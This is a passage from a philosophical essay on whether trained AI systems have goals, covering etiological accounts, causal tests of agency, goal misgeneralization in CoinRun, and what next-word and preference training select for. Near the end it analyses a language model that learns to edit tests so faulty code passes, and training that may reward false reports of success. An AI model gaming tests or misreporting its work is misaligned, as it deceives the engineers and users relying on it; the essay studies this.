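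This meets Butlin's condition about as clearly as DQN does, and the method resembles Monte Carlo control, which he accepts. So his denial that next-word predictors are agents doesn't apply to models trained this way.

A mathematical problem that the model answers without tools is a less clear case. If the whole answer counts as one output, the model makes a single choice and gets a single reward, as in a bandit problem. If each word counts as an output, the same answer is a long episode in which every word affects the next input. For Butlin, what counts as an output can affect whether a system is an agent. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before choosing one, and he argues that they are not agents because their outputs are whole sentences. For a model that reasons in writing, the word-by-word description seems better, because the model computes each word from the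 words before it and can write down an intermediate result to use later. When a model runs a program or opens a file, the choice of description matters less, because the result comes from outside the model partway through the task.

Butlin returned to these cases in 2024. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides hosted by Sorbonne University, summarises his verdicts. He regards basic language models as borderline cases because they can adapt to some extent to what is in their prompt. He counts chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback as agents, with a qualification. Their training makes them sensitive to instrumental value from word to word, but it scores each reply separately, not the whole conversation. Such a chatbot might choose a word for the sake of the reply without choosing a reply for the sake of a later one.

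A system can also learn without any change to its weights. In an experiment by Park and colleagues (2023), a language model controlled 25 characters in a virtual town. A surrounding program gave each character a written memory, a list of goals and periodic summaries of its experiences. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event. Butlin counts these characters as agents because their memories and summaries let them learn which actions serve their goals.

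Most large models have been through several kinds of training, so the same model can produce some outputs for the sake of later results and others merely because they are likely continuations of the text. For example, a model may run a program's tests because doing so led to reward, and apologise because apologies are common in the texts it learned to predict. It is therefore misleading to ask only whether the model as a whole is an agent. Butlin's account allows for both kinds of output because it starts with how each output came about.

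### When different effects would have produced a different policy

Applying Butlin's condition requires knowing how a system learned. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

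Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left with probability 0.3. If experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that has found this out over repeated trials will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four.

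A further experiment distinguishes ends from means. The experimenters let the mouse get the cheese equally often wherever it stands. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its goals, assuming, among other things, that agents always choose the best available policy.

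The ball in the bowl fails the test. Its "policy" is the rule by which its acceleration depends on its speed and the slope beneath it. Tilting the bowl changes the slope, so the ball rolls another way, but the rule stays the same. Gluing a wall across the bowl doesn't change the rule either. This answers the earlier worry that the ball, like the torpedo, adapts to a new target.

A thermostat also fails if one considers only the finished device. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the agent is the thermostat together with the process that created it, not the thermostat alone.

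Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning's training process as an agent, but not most of the policies it produces, because the process adapts and a frozen policy generally doesn't. If the coin and the chest in the two-room game swapped values, a frozen network would go on taking the key, but retraining would produce one that took the coin. Butlin still counts the frozen policy as an agent because of its past. They agree, though, that the process that made a simple policy explains much of its goal-directedness.

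If a finished system cannot detect a change in what its actions do, the test has to include the process that made it. People can usually detect such a change because someone can tell them. Some language models can too, even with frozen weights. If told in a prompt that the "save" command now deletes the file, a capable model can avoid the command. A frozen DQN cannot learn in a comparable way that the chest is empty.

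But if the causal test covers how a system was made, it no longer excludes the plumb line. Builders would have used something else if weights on strings had come to rest at an angle, so the plumb line and its makers together pass the test. The heart and natural selection together also pass, if natural selection counts as the process that created the heart. It is natural to say that the builders, not the plumb line, want the wall upright. The test can show that something in the larger system adapts to consequences, but not that the plumb line itself has a goal.

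### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise this approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, although two of them, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, also worked on "Discovering Agents". Their main objection is that the earlier paper doesn't define what separates *mechanisms*, such as the rule that determines where the cheese usually is, from ordinary variables, such as where it is today. The distinction matters because the paper's algorithm looks for policies that respond to changes in mechanisms. They show that one can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them.

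This difficulty affects the language model in the "save" example. We can describe the prompt either as news that a mechanism has changed, to which the model adapts its policy, or as one more input to a fixed rule, like the slope beneath the ball. The model's history gives a reason to treat it differently from the ball. If training rewarded the model for acting on such explanations, it acts on them partly because doing so led to success, whereas the ball's response to a slope isn't explained by where the slope leads.

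MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm gives only a yes or a no, and that it is too theoretical to apply in practice. They instead propose a score, based on Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with some level of competence than by assuming that it chooses at random.

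Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Its average accuracy, measured by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. Goal-directedness is 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random. It is also 0.69 with respect to cheese for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because such reliable avoidance is equally unlikely to be an accident.

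The score measures how strong the evidence is that a system is pursuing a goal, not how hard the system is trying. MacDermott and colleagues computed it for optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff and a goal area. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to three, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, although the policies were still optimal. More policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it.

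The equilibrium problem also arises here. A ball released with equal probability on the left or right side of a bowl always rolls towards the bottom. If we treat rolling left and rolling right as its two options and reaching the bottom as its goal, it scores 0.69, as high as the perfect mouse. Someone who shares Dennett's view could reply that attributing a goal to the ball isn't useful because a simple physical rule already predicts its motion, but the score doesn't take this into account because it compares the goal only with random choice.

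MacDermott and colleagues note other limits. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the goal, so measuring how far a language model aims at the text it produces would be uninformative. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if an early choice takes them into different situations, so they suggest that it may help to test behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do.

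### Whether a goal depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MacDermott's shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples concern goals whose achievement a system can't affect. If a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random.

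This is a serious problem for a measure based on present success, but less so for an etiological account. On that account, the mouse may still count as searching for cheese because such searches found cheese in the past, just as a cat at an empty mousehole is still hunting.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that interactions between agents make the calculations unmanageable. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the number of possible strategies grows exponentially. They accept that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent. Their argument is therefore a reason not to use such measures in realistic settings, but not a reason to doubt that there is a fact to measure.

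Other researchers look for goals inside a network. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a version of this idea by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then training another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

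The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The small networks sorted data points and, like AlexNet, had no goals in Butlin's sense. A task that can't be read from a network's raw weights may still be detectable from something else inside the network while it runs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead examines a language model's internal states during a navigation task, looking for representations of the model's surroundings and plans. It builds on earlier work that found a representation of the board inside a model trained to predict Othello moves.

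Rajcic and Søgaard are right that many of these verdicts depend partly on how the system is described. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model. Whether a language model's answer counts as one output or thousands also depends on the description. But some of the relevant facts don't depend on the observer. Anyone who can inspect the two learning rules can check that DQN's passes credit for a reward back to earlier moves and that AlexNet's does not.

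The most difficult question for accounts based on selection history is how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might even have learned to look only for something yellow. If all the cheese it ever found was yellow, its rewards would have been the same whether it was looking for cheese or for something yellow.

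## Which effect the training selected for

On an etiological account, the mouse that only ever found yellow cheese is seeking whichever effect explains why it still searches as it does. To identify its goal, we need to separate this effect from others that merely accompanied it. In 1984 Elliott Sober proposed a distinction for this purpose and illustrated it with a child's toy.

*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes Sober's example of a toy with four stacked platforms, whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Someone puts balls of different sizes and colours on the top platform and shakes the toy. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. Sober says that there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because the balls got through due to their size, not their colour. A small red ball would also have fallen through, and a large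 green one would have got stuck.

Selection for a property doesn't always give that property a function. Sober's toy only sorts balls by size, as waves sort rocks on a beach, so nobody would say that the balls are small in order to reach the bottom. But when something has the right kind of selection history, Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" helps to identify which of its effects is its function.

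Luque points out that selection for a property doesn't require a filter. He describes a computer game with blue and red balls of the same size, in which each blue ball adds two copies per generation and each red ball adds one. Starting with one ball of each colour, there are 81 blue balls and 16 red ones after four generations. No ball disappeared, but there was selection for being blue because the program made the copying rate depend on colour. This makes the distinction easier to apply to gradient descent, which strengthens some patterns in a network more than others and often eliminates none of them.

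Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that if two traits always occur together, we cannot tell which of them natural selection favoured. But we can tell that the toy selects for size, even if every small ball in the world is green, because its holes stop balls that are too wide, whatever their colour. This answer works whenever one of the two properties makes no difference to the result.

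### The frog that snaps at dark specks

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which feeds it because such things are often flies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Fodor imagined in 1990 that all the flies around the frog were small, dark and moving, and that nothing else was. The frog's target could then be flies, food, or small dark moving things. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet that someone flicks past it, it has made a mistake if its target is flies or food, but not if its target is small dark moving things.

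This case is harder than the toy because more than one property matters. Frogs snapped at flies because flies are small, dark and moving, but the frogs survived because flies are food. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin helped them take up more oxygen. This let them graze on higher ground, where the pasture was better in summer, so they were healthier and more likely to have offspring. Natural selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects, since each one led to the next.

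Sober's distinction therefore excludes properties that played no causal role, but it does not determine which link in such a chain was selected for. Philosophers have still often used it to try to settle what the frog's target is. Goode and Griffiths (1995) attacked this use in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, and *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that both sides misapply Sober's analysis.

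Several theories choose a link on other grounds. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means that food is present, because the frog's way of catching prey helped its ancestors only when food was there. Karen Neander held that the state means something small, dark and moving, because frogs' eyes have never responded to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that frogs did not have. Nicholas Agar combined the two answers and held that the state means small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez held that it means a fly, because being a fly explains why the other properties so often occur together.

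Millikan and Neander may both be right if we separate what the frog detects from what its snapping is for. Its eyes could detect a dark speck, and the function of its snapping could be to provide food. But we still have to decide whether food is also the frog's *goal*.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a better test for goals. The kimu are imaginary creatures that were all colour-blind until a mutation let some of them see red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Pietroski thinks these kimu want to see something red, but Millikan's theory implies that their visual state is about places without snorf.

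Pietroski seems right about what the kimu want. If someone planted red flowers in the valley, the kimu would presumably go down to look at them, whether or not the snorf was there. We can still say that the *function* of their climbing is to avoid the snorf. Wright similarly concluded that the goal of plankton was constant light, although the function of their movement was to secure oxygen. By the same standard, the frog's goal is food only if its behaviour now depends on food in some way, for example if it would learn to ignore specks that never fed it.

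We could also accept that there is no single right answer. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) argues that a state can have several candidate contents at once, and that this is tolerable because the candidates are limited. The frog's state might mean flies, food or dark specks, but it can't mean that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon. Bergman explains error as a departure from the precedent set by past successes. One could add that the frog is clearly wrong when it snaps at nothing, because it fails by every candidate. When it snaps at the pellet, it fails by some candidates and not by others, so there may be no fact about whether it made a mistake.

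### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created a similar ambiguity in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. The researchers trained a neural network for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else.

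The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and jumping over obstacles on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding enemies and pits. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

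Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was trying to reach the end wall by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it seems to have learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

The network's *critic*, which estimates future reward during training, instead gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them across 950 images. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had gone wrong, apparently because that state did not represent the coin.

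In another experiment, much like the yellow cheese case, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The rewards cannot explain this preference, because in training the yellow object and the diagonal line were always the same thing. The agent probably preferred the gem because colour was easier for its network to learn than shape.

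### Why a few moved coins helped

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much better at going for the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

A simple calculation shows how so few levels could matter. Suppose a network contains two equally strong policies, one that looks for the coin and one that just moves right. If the coin is always at the end, both earn 10 per level, and the reward gives neither an advantage. Now suppose that 2 per cent of levels have a moved coin, and that the policy of moving right finds it by luck in half of these. That policy then earns

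0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9

on average, while the other still earns 10. If their shares follow the replicator equation, the policy of looking for the coin becomes 99 times as common as its rival after about 46 units of time. Without the moved coins, their ratio would never change.

Real networks may not start with two such policies, and a small difference in reward isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

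### What the agent's goal was

Training passed credit back through whole levels, so the CoinRun agent meets Butlin's condition for having a goal. We can start to identify that goal by considering a different reward. If the programmers had rewarded reaching the end of the level instead of touching the coin, the agent would have earned the same rewards at the same moments, because the coin was always at the end. Given the same random choices, training would have produced exactly the same weights.

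The two training histories would still have differed in what caused the reward. In the actual one, the program checked whether the player had touched the coin, just as the holes in Sober's toy sort balls by size. If the programmers had moved the coin halfway through training, the reward would have moved with it. Training therefore selected *for* touching coins, and reaching the end only accompanied it. On Wright's account, the function of running right is to get coins, because the agent now runs right as a result of having got coins that way.

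An etiological account can therefore count running past the coin as a failure, because running right then doesn't do what it is for. The network isn't broken, however. Millikan would say that it is working outside the conditions in which its earlier behaviour succeeded, one of which was that the coin lay at the right-hand end.

It is much harder to say that the agent was *trying* to get the coin. If Trinh and Nguyen are right, nothing in it represented coins, so by Neander's reasoning training cannot have selected for sensitivity to them. The best verdict seems to be the same as for the kimu, that the agent's goal is to go right and the function of its going right is to get coins. When it goes past the coin without getting it, it achieves its goal, but its behaviour does not fulfil its function. This explains why it is natural to say both that the agent did something wrong and that it did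 exactly what it had learned to do.

Someone who shares Bergman's view could say instead that the agent's goal is indeterminate between getting the coin and reaching the end. The agent would clearly fail if an enemy caught it, since it would do neither. If it reached the end without the coin, there would be no fact about whether it had failed. Indeterminacy is more plausible for the frog than for this agent, because Langosco and colleagues separated the two candidate goals by experiment, and present behaviour can identify a goal even where the rewards in training do not.

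But present behaviour isn't enough to show that a system has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues tested their definition of goal misgeneralization on paths they constructed in a grid. They compared how well each path fitted an agent heading for some square with how well it fitted a *device*, which reacts by a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. Paths to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. The test therefore distinguishes a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. It doesn't distinguish a misdirected agent from a system settling into equilibrium, because a marble sliding straight to the bottom of a bowl would trace much the same kind of path. The CoinRun agent differs from the marble in that it jumps over pits because earlier jumps led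 to reward.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a practical way to settle what a training history leaves open. They used their company's algorithm to compare the training levels with unrewarded test levels and produce two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then only had to look at an image for each and choose one, which added a single bit of information that the original training had not contained. An agent trained further on the chosen reward got the coin in 71.70 per cent of the test levels.

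### Keys, chests and flawed rewards

In another game, called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to get the maximum reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

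During training, picking up a key earned no reward in itself, and the agent developed the habit of collecting keys because it led to open chests. The agent kept collecting keys even when they no longer helped it open chests. The function of this habit is still to open chests, so an etiological account implies that collecting the useless keys serves no purpose. Whether the agent now has collecting keys as a goal in its own right depends on its present behaviour, which suggests that it does.

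In all of these games the reward was correct, but the agents earned little of it in the new levels. When the reward is flawed, by contrast, a system can score highly while doing something its designers never intended, as Langosco and colleagues note.

Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 whenever it makes a faulty program pass its tests. In half of its attempts it tries to repair the program, and 40 per cent of these succeed. In the other half it edits the tests so that any program will pass, and 95 per cent of these succeed. The average reward is 0.675. Editing the tests earns 0.275 more than that on average, and trying to repair the program earns 0.275 less. Training will therefore make the model edit tests more often.

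The training selected for passing the tests, not for repairing the code, because edits that repaired nothing also earned the reward. The engineers had hoped the two effects would go together. When the model edits a test, it fails to do what the engineers wanted, but it makes no mistake by the standard of its own selection history.

The history does not show how such behaviour will generalise, because the same edits would earn the same reward whether the model had learned to get tests to pass, to change whatever produces its score, or to alter any file that blocks it. If the engineers locked the test files, a model that had learned to get tests to pass might repair the program, while one that had learned to change its score might look for another way to change it.

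In the experiment with Alice and Bob by Barzdukas and colleagues, training rewarded Alice's correct answers after label A. Her refusals after label B never earned a reward, but they still spread, because earlier training had made both behaviours part of one character. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* the correct answers and selection *of* the refusals. What a model learns from a flawed reward may likewise depend on what its network already connects with the behaviour that exploits the flaw.

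### What next-word training selects for

Philosophers writing about language models have mostly discussed what the models' internal states represent. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, begins with what counts as success for a model's outputs. Following Shea, he thinks this depends on which outcomes stabilised the model's behaviour. A frog's snap succeeds when it catches something nutritious, because that is what kept frogs snapping. For a language model, the outcome that counts as success depends on the kind of training.

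Next-word training adjusts the weights according to the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Williams concludes that this training stabilises a disposition to produce likely continuations. True statements are often likely continuations, but if a falsehood is more likely, the training does not penalise it.

For example, suppose that 100 texts contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and that 70 continue with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney". If the model gives Canberra a probability of p and Sydney the rest, its average loss is

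−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

This loss is smallest at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of about 1.39. Training would therefore make that model less accurate about Australia, because the texts contain mistakes and predicting them lowers the loss. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level, but in ordinary text, what is true and what is likely to be written often differ. Next-word training therefore fairly clearly selects for predicting what is likely to be written.

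Williams illustrates the difference with a model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people know yet. "Warsaw" is now a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is only to predict the next word, because people still usually write "Warsaw".

A model could still use facts about the world to predict text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model's internal states can be about anything outside language. For this, they say, a state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of human writers, and training must have selected the state because it carries that information. They tentatively argue that next-word training may sometimes be enough. Their best example is a model trained to predict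 moves in a board game. A state that tracks the board position helps the model predict which moves are legal, so training would strengthen that state because it tracks the board.

Others hold that next-word training makes a model's states represent language. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a theory like Millikan's to word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network encodes words, and argues that these embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* likewise concludes that the states of a model with only next-word training represent co-occurrence statistics, or how often words appear together.

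A frog's eye responds to light as a means of responding to the speck that reflects it, which is why Neander thinks the frog's visual state is about the speck and not the light. In next-word training, tracking the world is the means and predicting text is the end. A model that could predict words about Poland equally well without keeping track of Poland would have the same loss, so the training selects for tracking the world only where this helps prediction. It clearly helps with board games, but for capital cities a model might manage with patterns among words.

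Williams describes work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some models get from a country to its capital by adding a list of numbers to their internal state. When the researchers took the list used for Poland and added it while the model was processing "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The successes suggest that the model uses a relation between its states, but they don't show whether this relation tracks the link between countries and their capitals or the link between the names of countries and the names of capitals.

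Chen and colleagues went further and changed a model's internal state so that it matched a city's true location less closely. The model then gave more wrong answers about which country the city was in. Williams objects that these models were trained only to predict the next word, so the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less likely, not less true. He proposes adjusting a model's states to match either the facts or the patterns in the text more closely, to see which change improves its predictions more. That would be a good test because facts and text patterns can differ. For example, "Australia" and "Sydney" often appear together, although Sydney is not the capital.

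### What preference tuning adds

After next-word training, many companies train their models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Its score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Williams thinks tuning on raters' preferences changes what counts as success. If the raters prefer answers that are helpful and true, a false answer becomes less common *because* it is false. The tuned model would then make a mistake if it still answered "Warsaw" after Poland's capital had moved. Coelho Mollo and Millière also base their main argument on tuning. Where tuning rewards accuracy, it selects states for carrying information about the world, because an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is.

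"Do LLMs Really Represent the World?" concludes from the same procedure that tuning instead directs a model's states towards the *beliefs* people express in their texts and ratings. On this view, "Warsaw" would presumably still be correct as long as most people had not heard the news.

Sober's test supports this paper on one point. Suppose raters are comparing "Sydney" and "Canberra" as answers to a question about Australia's capital, and seven out of ten think it is Sydney. The reward model will learn to score "Sydney" higher, although it is wrong. If the raters then learned the truth, their preferences would change even though Australia's capital had not. The raters' beliefs, rather than the facts about Australia, directly affect the score.

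But facts can still affect training through people's beliefs. Most raters believe that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and they would prefer a different answer if France had a different capital. As with the antelopes' haemoglobin, there is a chain of causes: the fact affects the rater's belief, which affects the reward model's score, which affects the weights. Training selects for answers that are true, that people believe and that score well as long as these properties occur together, but when they don't, the score determines what training strengthens.

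In some other kinds of training, such as when a program checks mathematical answers, the reward doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the answer, only on whether it passes the check. A reliable check selects for correct answers more directly than human ratings do, though a faulty one selects for whatever exploits the fault.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes having states that are about the world from being able to detect and repair new errors in them. A model that relies only on its training could not detect that Poland had moved its capital, but one that can search recent news might. The same distinction applies to behaviour. Running past the coin is a failure given the CoinRun agent's selection history, but nothing in the agent can detect that failure.

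### From representations to goals

A system can represent something without having any goal, as AlexNet arguably did with pandas. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, tuned language models have states that are about the world. We would then know what information the models can use, but not what they use it for.

The first step in Williams's argument does apply to goals, because an outcome that stabilised a behaviour can set the standard for a goal as well as for a representation. Williams writes that a model with only next-word training has the "function or goal" of predicting the next word. But by Butlin's condition, next-word training gives the model only the function, and tuning with reinforcement learning is a better candidate for producing goals.

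David Papineau's theory connects desire to selection more directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. If something in a tuned model works like a desire, it would then be for whatever effect earned the reward. But the encyclopedia points out that people may want sex without wanting babies, even though babies are the reason selection favoured the desire. The kimu and the CoinRun agent raise the same problem. Selection history seems to identify a desire's function better than its object.

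New desires raise another problem. The encyclopedia's example is someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so selection can't have favoured the desire for its effects. Papineau can reply that people build new desires from concepts that already have a selection history, but he would then need to explain why other desires don't get their content the same way.

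Language models often receive requests that may never have come up in training, such as renaming a folder of photographs after rivers. But training did reward them for carrying out many other instructions. Millikan's idea of a derived function, which covers the chameleon's new shade of yellow, fits this case well. A model's disposition to follow instructions could have the function of doing whatever the instruction describes, and the instruction would then supply the particular goal.

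It remains unclear whether training selected for following instructions or for *seeming* to follow them. A false report of success earns the same score as a true one when raters can't tell them apart. As in CoinRun, the reward can distinguish the two only in cases where they lead to different outcomes. Raters provide such cases when they catch a false report, as the few moved coins did in CoinRun, but the maze experiment suggests that a few cases will not always be enough.

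## Whether the history belongs to the model or to its designers

When a company tunes a language model on people's preferences, the training changes the model's weights, the company tells the raters what to look for, and customers get the answers. The question of whether this history belongs to the model or to its designers can therefore be about whose dispositions (tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances) the training kept or changed, who set the standard for keeping them, or whom the result serves.

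### The sheepdog and the shepherd

For generations, shepherds have bred from the dogs that gathered sheep best. The dispositions they selected, such as circling a flock and crouching in front of it, belong to the dogs, but the shepherds set the standard for good work and benefit from the result. A young collie that slips out at night and rounds up a neighbour's flock is still trying to gather the sheep, even though this serves nobody and would horrify its owner.

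The answers can also differ where there is no designer. A reed warbler feeds the cuckoo chick in its nest because natural selection favoured warblers that fed whatever begged there, usually their own young. The warbler is trying to feed the chick, although nobody set a standard for it to meet and the feeding benefits the cuckoo.

In both cases the goal belongs to the animal whose dispositions selection kept, regardless of who set the standard or who benefits. This suggests that if training an AI system produces a goal, the goal isn't the designers' merely because they chose the reward or make money from the result. The comparison doesn't show that any AI system has goals, since a thermostat has dispositions too.

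### Whether a machine's agency comes from its designer

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) examines the argument that a machine's agency can only derive from its designer's. On this view, the design determines what a machine is for and what it does, so its actions extend the designer's actions, even when they surprise the designer. Dennett wrote his story of the robot and its sleeping owner in reply to a similar idea.

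The version Berkich takes most seriously comes from a 1981 paper by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. In outline, it runs as follows.

(1) To be an agent in its own right, a thing must be able to form intentions.

Forming an intention requires a first-person perspective, because to intend to do something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought.

Machines cannot have a first-person perspective, because they only apply rules to the information they receive, and no amount of information about a person is the same as thinking of that person as "I".

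Oedipus illustrates the gap in (3). He demands that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer, and he could learn a great deal about the killer and still not realise that it is him.

Berkich replies that (2) is too strict even for people. A caveman who scrambles up a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger has no time to think about himself first. Donald Davidson's analysis of intention requires only that the agent favours some result, believes that the action will bring it about, and acts because of this attitude and belief. Baker herself later allowed that a dog digging for a buried bone reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself.

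Against (3), Berkich argues that Baker thinks of programming too narrowly, as if every machine were like a certain wind-up toy car. The car's route depends on the notches in a plastic disk, so whoever cuts the notches decides where the car goes. A machine that learns is more like a car that cuts new notches for itself when it meets obstacles. Some programs evolve, as a computer repeatedly mutates them and discards those that do badly, and Berkich says that strictly speaking such programs have no programmer. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the obstacles and chose their own routes, using information that nobody had given them in advance. Berkich concludes that this was forming an intention "of the crudest sort", but adds that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes.

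This reply succeeds for dispositions. Nobody put the new notches in the disk, so the car's current tendencies are not simply its maker's plan in another form. But people still set the standard. Somebody decided that programs which leave the car stuck against a wall should disappear, and mission control chose the rovers' destinations. This needn't be a problem for Berkich, since a sheepdog can have goals of its own even though a breeder set the standard for its ancestors.

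### Goals that people build in

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an AI system can have what Popa calls minimal agency, which requires a system to be distinct from its surroundings, to do something by itself, and to do it according to a goal or norm. But the goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve the system, and "does not belong to the AI itself".

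Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed, and in uncertain cases it overestimates the risk of self-harm. Such software may set its own sub-goals, but its makers chose the overall goal of getting people to seek help. Popa accepts that training, like evolution, retains some behaviours rather than others, but thinks it matters that a human design guides what training retains. The same would be true of artificial organisms that could reproduce. If scientists gave them this ability because it was cheaper than building each generation from scratch, their reproduction would serve the research project.

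Popa is right about who set the standard and whom the result serves, but dog breeding suggests that these facts don't settle whose goal it is. Breeders have their own purposes in deciding which dogs mate, but the dogs' interest in mating is hardly the breeders' interest.

Popa's strongest reason concerns responsibility. If a robot toy learns to race around a flat and knocks a child over, its makers should answer for it, and an account of the robot that left out human goals might imply that nobody was responsible. This is a good reason to include the makers in the account, but they can be responsible without the robot's goals being theirs. When a dog bites a postman, its owner may have to pay for the injury even though biting him was the dog's goal and not the owner's.

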